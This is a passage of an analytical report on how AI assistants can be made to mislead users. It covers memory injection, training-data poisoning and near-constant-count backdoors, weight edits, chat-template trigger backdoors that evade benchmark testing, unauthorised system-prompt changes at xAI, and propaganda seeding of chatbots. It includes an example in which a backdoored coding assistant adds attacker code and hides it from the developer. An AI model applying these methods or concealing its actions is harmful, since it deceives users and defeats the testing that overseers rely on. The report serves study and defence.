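*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini, cites an earlier demonstration in which a planted note persisted in the assistant's "Saved Info". The study describes the harm from disinformation spread this way as mainly psychological and rates the financial impact as negligible. That rating is hard to reconcile with the study's own example, in which a planted memory makes Gemini recommend investing in a crowdfunding project.

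### What users can inspect and delete

Most assistants with memory have a settings page that lists the saved notes. Microsoft says the list in Microsoft 365 Copilot is under Settings > Chat > Copilot chat > Manage settings > Personalization > Saved memories. Users can delete individual notes there or turn the feature off. Microsoft advises deleting any note the user doesn't remember creating, and clearing the memory from time to time after clicking on suspicious links. Users can also hover over a button before clicking it to see whether its link leads to an AI assistant and contains more than a request for a summary.

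The tenant would have to recognise that the note did not come from them. A note that a home safety website is reliable sounds like something the tenant might have said, and the list may not show where the note came from. Notes that name a company, website or product are the most worth questioning.

Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, and Reflectiz suggests asking it to list the sources it has saved as trusted. Either might expose a planted note, but the settings page is the better check because a model's description of its own memory can be incomplete.

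Deleting the note may not be enough. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents wrote new notes after each task, and some of these repeated the planted text. When planted material came back from memory, at least some of it came from these later notes in 18–40% of cases with the plain version and 37–63% with the refined versions. The same idea could also survive in a summary of past chats, so it makes sense to delete the conversation that began with the click too. How well any of this works is uncertain, because Pulipaka and colleagues didn't systematically test deletion, correction or review by users.

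A company can try to trace the click with Microsoft's security software, which lets administrators search for links that carry memory requests and, with an added feature, see who clicked on them. The search goes back 30 days at most. If an employee had clicked the tenant's button in March and asked about alarms five weeks later, administrators could no longer find the record of the click.

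## Can the model or its standing instructions be altered to mislead users?

A planted note in an assistant's memory affects one user. A change to the model or its system prompt can affect everyone who uses the assistant, and the tenant has no settings page that would reveal it. There are four ways to make such a change:

| Route | Access the attacker needs | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
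| Training data | The ability to publish text that a developer later collects, or to supply examples for fine-tuning | Until the developer trains the effect away or replaces the model |
| The model's parameters, also called weights | The ability to edit or retrain a copy of the model and get others to use it | As long as anyone uses that copy |
| Files distributed with the model | The ability to publish a modified copy of a model that anyone can download | Through restarts and in every product built on the copy, until someone replaces the file |
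| System prompt | Permission to edit the operator's instructions, or stolen access to them | Until the operator notices and restores the old text |

### False medical claims in training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so an attacker can influence a model without accessing the developer's computers. Deleting false text from the web after a model has been trained on it doesn't correct the model, because its parameters already reflect that text.

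Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack on medical advice in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They replaced a small part of a popular training dataset with false medical claims, trained models on the result, and had clinicians check the models' output for harmful content. In the test with the least false text, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre whose researchers led the study, calls the increase in the risk of medical harm significant. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety service, concludes that even a small amount of misinformation could produce models that endanger patients.

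The usual tests did not reveal the problem. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the altered models did about as well as unaltered ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers used. Such benchmarks consist mostly of exam-style questions on many subjects, so a narrow attack barely changes the score. Choosing the right answer from a list is also a different task from writing advice. TechSpot adds that the researchers tried and failed to repair the models by changing the prompts and by further training on instructions.

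A rise of 4.8% also means the attack left most of the output unchanged. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them only for the experiment. A commercial assistant goes through much more training and may look up medical sources before it answers. The study is good evidence that standard benchmarks can miss planted falsehoods, but weaker evidence of how many patients a real attack would mislead.

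An attacker might instead poison the examples that developers use for fine-tuning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, October 2025) reports that both open and proprietary models were vulnerable to this in tests on advice about preventing, diagnosing and treating disease. The poisoned examples again had little effect on benchmark scores. AutoPoison had produced a similar result with brand names two years earlier, though on much weaker models.

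For products that read outside documents, indirect prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, an article on how hospitals should manage these models. An attacker who plants poisoned text can't be sure that any developer will train on it.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Alber and colleagues measured false text as a share of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that share, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to contribute more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether it does in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

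Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest normally were. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into each model's training data. These documents were designed to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish when a particular trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

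The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one, so the number of documents predicted success far better than their share of the text did.

The difference between needing a share of the training data and needing a fixed number of documents becomes very large for bigger models. According to an estimate in the NIST taxonomy, a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.001% of that would have to contribute 110 million tokens. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is about 260 times fewer. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model that large, since the biggest in the experiment had 13 billion parameters.

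The main result of Souly and colleagues concerns gibberish output, which is an availability failure rather than deception. They also created a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and another, added during fine-tuning, that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The switch to German is a little closer to deception because the model keeps writing real language in a form the attacker chose, but an English-speaking user would notice it immediately.

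A false belief is probably harder to plant than a reaction to a trigger. Nothing else in the training data shows what should follow an invented trigger, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents. A great deal of accurate text contradicts a false claim about a common vaccine, and a larger dataset contains more of that text. A false claim about the Alder 2 alarm would be easier to plant, because so few pages mention the alarm that a few hundred false ones could make up most of the training data about its sensor.

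Two earlier experiments are more relevant to misleading users. Wan and colleagues (2023), as cited by Souly and colleagues, needed as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to change a model's beliefs without a trigger, for example to make it prefer one product to another. The effect survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. But the poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pre-training data, more than 600 times the share that was enough to make the 13-billion-parameter models produce gibberish.

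Although 0.1% of a training dataset is a large share, an attacker may be able to poison that much. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. None of these experiments shows that 250 documents could make a model treat a false claim as true.

How long a backdoor lasts is also uncertain. When Souly and colleagues kept training their German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning developers do before releasing an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Earlier results on backdoor survival are mixed.

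### Models with altered weights

An attacker who can change a model's parameters can make it mislead users without relying on its developer to collect the attacker's web pages as training data. Changing the parameters of ChatGPT or Gemini would take an insider or a break-in. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, so an attacker can alter a copy and republish it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described an early version of this kind of attack in *Spinning Language Models* (2022). A "spun" model summarises or translates normally until the text contains a chosen name, such as that of a politician or company. It then stays on topic but gives its output the attacker's chosen slant. The researchers trained summarising models to write positive summaries of any text containing the chosen name, and the summaries still scored well on the usual measures of quality. Because the trigger is a name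 that readers care about, users activate the backdoor themselves when they ask about that person or company.

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to show how a single false fact could spread. The edited model, PoisonGPT, named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but answered other questions normally. The company published it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. The edited and original models' scores differed by 0.1 percentage points on the benchmark Mithril Security used to compare them.

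Researchers then did the same with medical facts on a larger scale. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, from 2024, reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights could insert incorrect biomedical facts, which then appeared in its answers. The researchers confirmed this with 1,025 false facts, and the model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks. The 1.1% figure shows how precise the edit can be, but it hardly limits an attacker, because anyone who can change 1% of a model's weights can change all of them.

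All three demonstrations used models that are now obsolete, and none measured whether anyone was misled. They showed that someone can alter a narrow part of what a model says without harming the rest. A company that downloads such a model would find it hard to design a test that catches the change, because it would have to ask about the one altered fact.

### Files that come with the model

An attacker may be able to mislead users without changing the model's weights. People who download an open model usually get a single file containing both the weights and a chat template, a small program that arranges the system prompt, the user's question and earlier messages into the text the model reads. Because the template runs before every answer, it can also add instructions to that text, though most users think of it as formatting.

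In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) altered this program without changing the model and tested the effect on 18 open models from seven families. The altered template added a hidden instruction only if the user's question contained a particular everyday phrase. The instruction led the model to give wrong but believable answers.

The researchers put 500 factual questions to each model under each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase. Accuracy is the share of the 500 questions that the model answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, scored 0.960 with the original template and no trigger, which is 480 correct answers. With the altered template and the trigger it scored 0.072, or 36 correct answers. Some models resisted better:

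| Model | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.972 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.960 | 0.072 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.900 | 0.220 |
| Mistral-8B | 0.884 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.928 | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.900 | 0.676 |
| Average of all 18 models | 0.896 | 0.148 |

The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model correctly answered the priesthood without the trigger but said medicine when the trigger was present.

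Ordinary testing misses the change because the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original when the trigger is absent. The model then receives the same input and behaves in the same way, however many questions the tester asks. Suppose that a share f of the test questions happens to contain the trigger. The expected score of Llama-3.1-8B is then

(1 − f) × 0.960 + f × 0.072 = 0.960 − 0.888f.

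If no question contains the trigger, the tester sees a score of 0.960. If one question in a hundred does, the expected score falls to about 0.951. In a test of 500 questions, the random choice of questions gives the score a standard error of about 0.009, so the tester could easily attribute the drop to chance.

Within the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, larger models gave fewer correct answers under attack than smaller ones. Fogel and colleagues think models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit this way, because the hidden instruction appears in the same position as a legitimate system prompt. They found a correlation but don't claim to have shown the cause.

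Qwen3-4B kept three-quarters of its normal accuracy, but treating this as a safety feature would be risky. In separate tests with AI agents, Qwen3-8B also resisted attacks better than two other models, carrying out the attacker's aim in 19% of cases, compared with 61% and 69%. The researchers read the reasoning Qwen3-8B wrote before acting. In most of the failed attacks, it had either focused on the user's task or reached its length limit before it finished reasoning. In every successful attack, it had identified the hidden instruction and prioritized it. The researchers did not report a similar analysis of the factual questions, so the reason for Qwen3-4B's score is unknown.

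The same method could add a link of the attacker's choice to an answer. This worked about 90% of the time on average when the link was visible. In a demonstration, the altered template led a coding assistant to add the attacker's code to a web application it was building. The assistant told the developer about the legitimate changes but not the added code, so both the developer and the application's future visitors would have been victims.

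This route affects people and companies that run open models themselves. It reaches ChatGPT users only if someone alters OpenAI's own files. Many organisations are still exposed. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted about 180,000 collections of models in the compact file format that the researchers studied. Volunteers often make these versions from a developer's original release, so anyone who downloads one has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer.

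Hugging Face's automatic security scans did not flag the altered models that the researchers uploaded and later removed. The scans look for malicious software, and the template contained only ordinary formatting commands and text. In June 2025 Hugging Face told the researchers that this was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust. Few users could do this in practice. A company with technical staff can at least compare a template with the original developer's version, but it can't easily do the same with billions of parameters.

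### The unauthorised change to Grok

An attacker can change a system prompt by editing a page of text, without training the model or making a new copy of it. The edit affects the next answer every user gets. The attacker needs access to the operator's own system, so employees are the most obvious suspects.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics such as sport. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early on 14 May. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated xAI's internal policies. The company did not name the person responsible.

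xAI said that the person had got round its normal review of prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could examine them, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch for problems at all hours. Publishing the prompts gives outsiders something that they rarely have with other assistants, although they still have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

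If xAI's account is accurate, the change to Grok was an integrity attack, because the person who made it had no right to alter Grok's purpose. It failed as deception because the answers were so out of place that thousands of people noticed within hours. A change that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much less obvious.

Three months earlier, in February 2025, users found a less conspicuous change. Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or xAI's founder, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking and that the company had reversed it. Users found the instruction by reading the system prompt, which Grok would reveal, and could hardly have detected it from the answers alone.

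Both explanations come from xAI, and outsiders can't check them. A disobedient employee or someone authorized to edit a system prompt could add the same words to it, and only the first case would clearly be an attack.

### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

In October 2026 WhatsApp had to explain instructions it had written for an AI system. The instructions were in its help pages but never appeared on the screen. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports that the data-deletion company Redact found them. Redact read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and counted 102 hidden passages on 80 of them.

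Most of the instructions were harmless. They explained terms that users confuse or directed questions to the right page, and one protected children by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age. Two were different. The first covered people who want to delete their account but can't do it in the app because they have lost their phone or number. The chatbot was not to recommend a data protection regulator or suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account for them. The visible advice was to wait for automatic deletion, which can take up to a year in the United States. The second barred the chatbot from discussing privacy laws once a user had mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court, even if the user brought those laws up.

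The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) contrasts this with WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe, which states users' right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another regulator. That right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. A user who asked the chatbot instead of reading the policy might not learn about it.

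WhatsApp told the magazine *WIRED* that the instructions were meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug. It said it wanted the chatbot to give good advice about WhatsApp and not to offer legal advice. By 18 October the hidden text was gone from all 80 pages. Its removal doesn't show that WhatsApp changed the chatbot, because the company could have fixed the bug and kept using the instructions.

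Nobody has shown that the chatbot followed the instructions. Redact examined them but did not test the chatbot's answers. Redact also sells software for deleting personal data, so it benefits from stories about how hard deletion is, but Internet Archive copies of the pages support its account of their contents. Rijo (2026) adds in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* that the hidden text sat near a label in the page's code containing the abbreviation for "large language model", which fits WhatsApp's explanation that the text was written for a chatbot.

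There is a good case for not calling this an attack. WhatsApp was deciding the purpose of its own product, like the operator whose shopping assistant favours house brands. Nobody broke into anything or misled WhatsApp about what its product was doing. Companies give human support staff similar rules, often for sensible reasons. For example, a chatbot that misinterprets the GDPR could cause a user to miss a deadline or bring a hopeless claim.

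The argument for using the word starts with the user. Someone who has lost a phone and asks how to delete an account expects to hear the options that exist. If a hidden instruction makes the chatbot leave out the regulator, the answer puts WhatsApp's interests ahead of that person's, just as an omission planted by an outsider would put the outsider's interests first. The user can't see the instruction in either case. On this view, a system's purpose is what its operator tells the public it is for, so a secret instruction that works against that purpose undermines the system's integrity even if the operator wrote it.

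Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes a position between these two. It lets operators restrict what Claude helps with, but not turn Claude against its users. By default, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. A chatbot following that rule could tell users that it can't discuss the GDPR.

By that standard the two WhatsApp instructions differ. Refusing to interpret the law limits the service, and the second passage included an instruction to refer users with legal matters to a qualified lawyer. Keeping quiet about the regulator is harder to defend, because the option to complain is already in WhatsApp's own policy and mentioning it is not legal advice. If the chatbot followed that instruction, its answer could fairly be called misleading. Calling it an "integrity attack" would still be wrong, because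 that would put a company's decisions about its own product in the same category as interference by people who have no authority over it.

The same text is harder to classify when another company's assistant reads it. If a user had asked ChatGPT about deleting a WhatsApp account, ChatGPT might have fetched the help page with the hidden passage in it. WhatsApp has no right to instruct OpenAI's product, so the passage would have worked as an indirect prompt injection. If WhatsApp's explanation is true, it did not intend this effect, so this would not be an attack either.

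Who can correct a misleading instruction depends on who wrote it. When an outsider or a disobedient employee changes a system prompt, the operator has a strong incentive to find the change and reverse it, as xAI said it did. If the operator wrote the instruction itself, its security team has no unauthorized change to reverse, and users have to rely on regulators, consumer law or someone who happens to read the page's code.

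## Is state propaganda being planted in chatbot answers?

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy Russian propaganda, translate it by machine and republish it on a huge scale. Chatbots sometimes repeat the network's false stories and cite its pages. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because someone planted the stories for AI systems to find, or because the chatbots found no better sources.

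### What the network publishes

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), Viginum found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the sites. NewsGuard tracks false claims in the news and sells its data to technology companies.

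The sites publish nothing original. Software copies material from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, then posts it on sites aimed at particular countries, languages and politicians. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the US nonprofit American Sunlight Project, sampled ten of the network's 97 sites. It found that the ten published an average of 213.4 articles each in 48 hours, and estimated that the whole network publishes more than 3.6 million a year.

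The estimate is rough because one site published more than half of the articles in the sample. It is probably also too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the other ten sites combined. The network has since grown. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, a NewsGuard report (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), puts its output for 2025 at 6.3 million articles on nearly 300 sites.

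Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, and half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, and their pages often fail to scroll.

### Does the network write for machines?

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's most likely audience is the programs that search engines and AI developers use to collect web pages. It called the technique "LLM grooming", which means putting material online to make large language models (LLMs) more likely to reproduce a particular narrative. The material could reach a model through its training data or through retrieval.

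The nonprofit also considered two motives that involve human readers, and said all three could apply at once. The network might want to saturate the internet so that people come across its stories elsewhere. It might also want people to see the same story on several apparently separate sites, since people tend to believe claims they have seen before. Low traffic is weak evidence against either motive, because Wikipedia articles have cited the network's pages and could spread its stories to many more people.

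Sources disagree on whether the network predates ChatGPT, so its timing doesn't show whether it was built to influence chatbots. The American Sunlight Project dates the network's creation to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, but NewsGuard dates its launch to April 2022, seven months before. Viginum found that the operators had tried to raise the sites in search rankings, which would help the sites reach people as well as AI systems.

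John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, has made the most explicit statement of intent. He told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that Russian propagandists had thought of the idea, but NewsGuard does not show that Dougan speaks for the people who run the Pravda network. Kremlin campaigns also often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, according to *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). It is reasonable to infer from how the network operates that it is intended to influence AI systems, but nobody has confirmed this with evidence from inside the network.

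### NewsGuard's audit of March 2025

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, about 15 false stories that the network had spread. Its analysts put three questions about each story to each chatbot:

- An "innocent" question asked neutrally about the claim.
- A "leading" question assumed that the claim was true and asked for details.
- A "malign" request tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions meant to get round its safeguards.

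Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false story, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither. For example, when asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots accepted the false claim that he had.

NewsGuard asked the chatbots only about stories that it already knew to be false and that the network had spread. Most people's questions are about something else, so the 33.6% figure doesn't show how often the answers people receive from chatbots contain Russian propaganda.

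The malign requests also make the result harder to apply to ordinary users, who don't ask for misinformation. NewsGuard reported one rate for all three styles together, and the rate for the other two could be much lower. If 60% of the 150 malign requests produced false answers, they would account for 90 of the 151 false answers. The other 61 would come from the 300 innocent and leading questions, so the rate for ordinary users would be about 20%. It would be 33.6% if all three styles worked equally well.

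Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's false articles, and some of those debunked the story. At least 95 of the 151 false answers therefore contained no such link. Some of them may still have relied on the network, since two of the ten chatbots did not cite sources, but the audit can't show how many.

### NewsGuard's later tests

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The monitor used ten false claims about the news in general, unlike the March 2025 audit, so the drop from 33.6% doesn't show that chatbots had become better at recognising the network's stories.

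NewsGuard's results for individual chatbots vary widely. In a 2025 round, Inflection's Pi repeated false claims 57% of the time, Perplexity 47%, ChatGPT and Meta AI 40% each, and Claude 10%, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard attributed a general rise in the rates to live web search. Chatbots that used to decline some questions now answer them from search results, which propagandists can influence.

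Claude then did worse in an April 2026 test of its free version. Marchl and colleagues asked innocent and leading questions about ten pro-Kremlin claims, and Claude repeated the claim in three of 20 answers, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such sources in 4% of answers to similar questions. If the true rate were still 4% and the answers were independent, Claude would cite these sources in three or more of 20 answers about 4% of the time. This result justifies testing Claude again with more questions, but it isn't enough to establish a trend.

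The same test suggests that malign requests do not always raise the rate. With ten pro-Iranian claims included, Claude repeated falsehoods in seven of 40 answers to innocent and leading questions, but in only two of 20 answers to malign requests.

In July 2026, the US public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They did not include malign requests. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use.

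### The explanation by data voids

Alyukov and colleagues tested NewsGuard's conclusion in a study that the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* published in October 2025. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known claims that the press had widely debunked, and five were about obscure claims from the network's own pages. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

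Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four did both, using a Pravda link to back up the claim. Of the other 30 answers that cited the network, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, while a third presented the network's pages as one side of "conflicting reports". That framing can still mislead readers, who may conclude that reliable sources disagree.

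All 34 citations appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, and none in answers to questions about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming should affect answers to all kinds of questions. They think data voids, subjects with few reliable sources, explain the pattern better.

The study's 416 answers provide less evidence than 416 independent answers would. Three of the four chatbots gave the same verdict on a false claim almost every time they received the same question, so repeating a question added little evidence about how they would answer others. The comparison between obscure and well-known subjects is based on 13 questions, and nearly all the citations came from Copilot.

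The two audits also measured different things. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that confirmed the claim. Their study also left out Perplexity and Pi, which had the highest rates in NewsGuard's 2025 results. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions. Without that list, nobody can work out how much of the gap each difference explains.

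NewsGuard seems not to have replied to the study directly, but it doesn't dispute that data voids matter. Its co-chief executive, Crovitz, blames them in the title of his commentary, *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) treats them as gaps that propagandists exploit. For example, after a Russian attack on a Ukrainian city in January 2025, Russian media invented a Danish pilot, Jepp Hansen, and claimed he had died there. Several chatbots repeated the story. Because Hansen didn't exist, no reliable outlet had written about his death before the story appeared.

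This example weakens the prediction that grooming should affect every kind of question. A network that republishes everything will have the most influence on subjects that few other sources cover, even if its operators never look for data voids. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, but doubt that this one does, because it copies stories regardless of how widely the Western press has covered them. Their results are evidence that the network has not changed chatbots' answers about Ukraine in general, but they don't rule out that it plants false answers on obscure subjects.

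### Larger tests in 2026

Three studies from 2026 used more questions or answers, and their results depend heavily on the subjects covered. In December, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) described a study of 6,000 questions and nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Software wrote the questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, so the researchers did not choose them individually.

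The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 chatbot answers about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda organisation under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because Kremlin-aligned sites promote them and the mainstream press hardly covers them.

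| Study | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda narratives | Under 10% of answers agreed with them |
| Greene and Shapiro | Ordinary news about Ukraine | A lower rate still |
| InternetUA, on the Demos study | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported the claim, 31% used it without naming its origin, and 52% rebutted it |
| GDI | False or contested claims in data voids | About 70% repeated the claim |

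GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim but attributed it to Russia or questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers (0.70 × 0.28). Mistral did so in 48%, or about 34% of all its answers (0.71 × 0.48). Both shares are well above the rate Greene and Shapiro found for propaganda narratives in general. The studies used different models and scoring, but the data void explanation would predict this gap.

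Counting citations gives more alarming results. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, states that major AI platforms cite propaganda in most answers about international conflicts. But a chatbot can cite a state outlet to report or dispute a government's claims, as most answers with Pravda links did in the study by Alyukov and colleagues.

### Has the network reached training data?

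*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), provides the most direct evidence on training data. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training. The archive contained 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. But a single monthly edition of the archive has around two billion pages, or 50,000 for each of those articles.

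Developers filter archived text before training a model on it, so a page in the archive may not end up in the model. DFRLab therefore tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, could continue a known article from its opening sentence. The model reproduced a 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. It could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

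The researchers couldn't run a proper test on the Pravda network, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. The RT result shows that a model can memorise state propaganda, but not that it treats the article as true or would repeat its claims when asked an ordinary question. DFRLab also cites the experiment with 250 malicious documents, but that did not test whether a model would come to treat a false claim as true.

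States may influence models through training data without planting text for that purpose. According to NPR, a study in *Nature* found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and that the pattern was similar for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of what its country's newspapers print also controls much of the text a model learns from in that country's language.

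### Would the answers be better without the network?

To show that the network causes false answers, researchers need to compare how often chatbots give them with and without its pages:

effect = Pr[false answer with the pages] − Pr[false answer without the pages].

The audits measure only the first probability. GDI came closer to measuring both by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers involved one of those sites, and with it only one did. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. GDI had proposed such lists as a remedy, so it had no reason to play down their effect. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

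NewsGuard found something similar in May 2025. Sadeghi writes that some chatbots had stopped citing the network but repeated the same stories from other Russian sources. Copilot switched to citing the network's posts on the Russian social media site VK, according to The Decoder. The network only copies what others publish, so excluding its sites leaves the original stories online.

Adding reliable information may matter more than removing unreliable pages. In *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), NewsGuard limited a model to publishers it considered reliable and supplied its own debunking of any false claim it recognised. The model repeated none of the claims in 30 prompts, while ten ordinary chatbots repeated them 20% of the time. But NewsGuard sells both sets of data, and it made both changes at once. The debunkings also covered the claims used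 in the test. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

NPR's comparison with search engines also suggests that much of the problem comes from web search. The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results linked to them. If the network had found a way to influence AI systems in particular, chatbots would probably cite such sites more often than search engines link to them.

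The network's enormous output is well documented, and chatbots sometimes repeat its stories as fact, mostly on subjects that few reliable sources cover. Some false answers are closely linked to the network. Claude, for example, confirmed a fabricated report about Ukrainian soldiers in France and cited one of the network's pages as its source. Nobody has shown that chatbots would give noticeably fewer false answers if the network disappeared but the outlets it copies remained, or that training on its articles has changed what any model treats as true.

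## Do people notice manipulated answers, and do they act on them?

The researchers who audited chatbots for Russian propaganda counted false answers, but they didn't measure how many readers believed one. Most research on integrity attacks has the same gap. A manipulated answer about carbon monoxide alarms harms the tenant only after four steps:

1. The assistant shows the tenant an answer that recommends the Alder 2 because of an attack.
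2. The tenant doesn't notice that anyone has influenced the answer.
3. The tenant believes that the Alder 2 is the best choice.
4. The tenant buys it.

Most attack studies measure only whether the attack changes the model's answer. For instance, Zhang and colleagues got deep-research agents to name invented restaurants and counted the reports that did so, but they didn't have people use those reports to choose a restaurant.

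The second step can also fail to matter. Someone may spot a sales pitch and buy the product anyway, so the chance that a person acts on a manipulated answer is

Pr[act] = Pr[notice] × Pr[act given notice] + Pr[not notice] × Pr[act given not notice].

If people who notice manipulation are as likely to act on a manipulated answer as people who don't, making manipulation easier to spot won't protect people. An experiment also needs a comparison group, because some people would have made the same choice without the manipulated answer.

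### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

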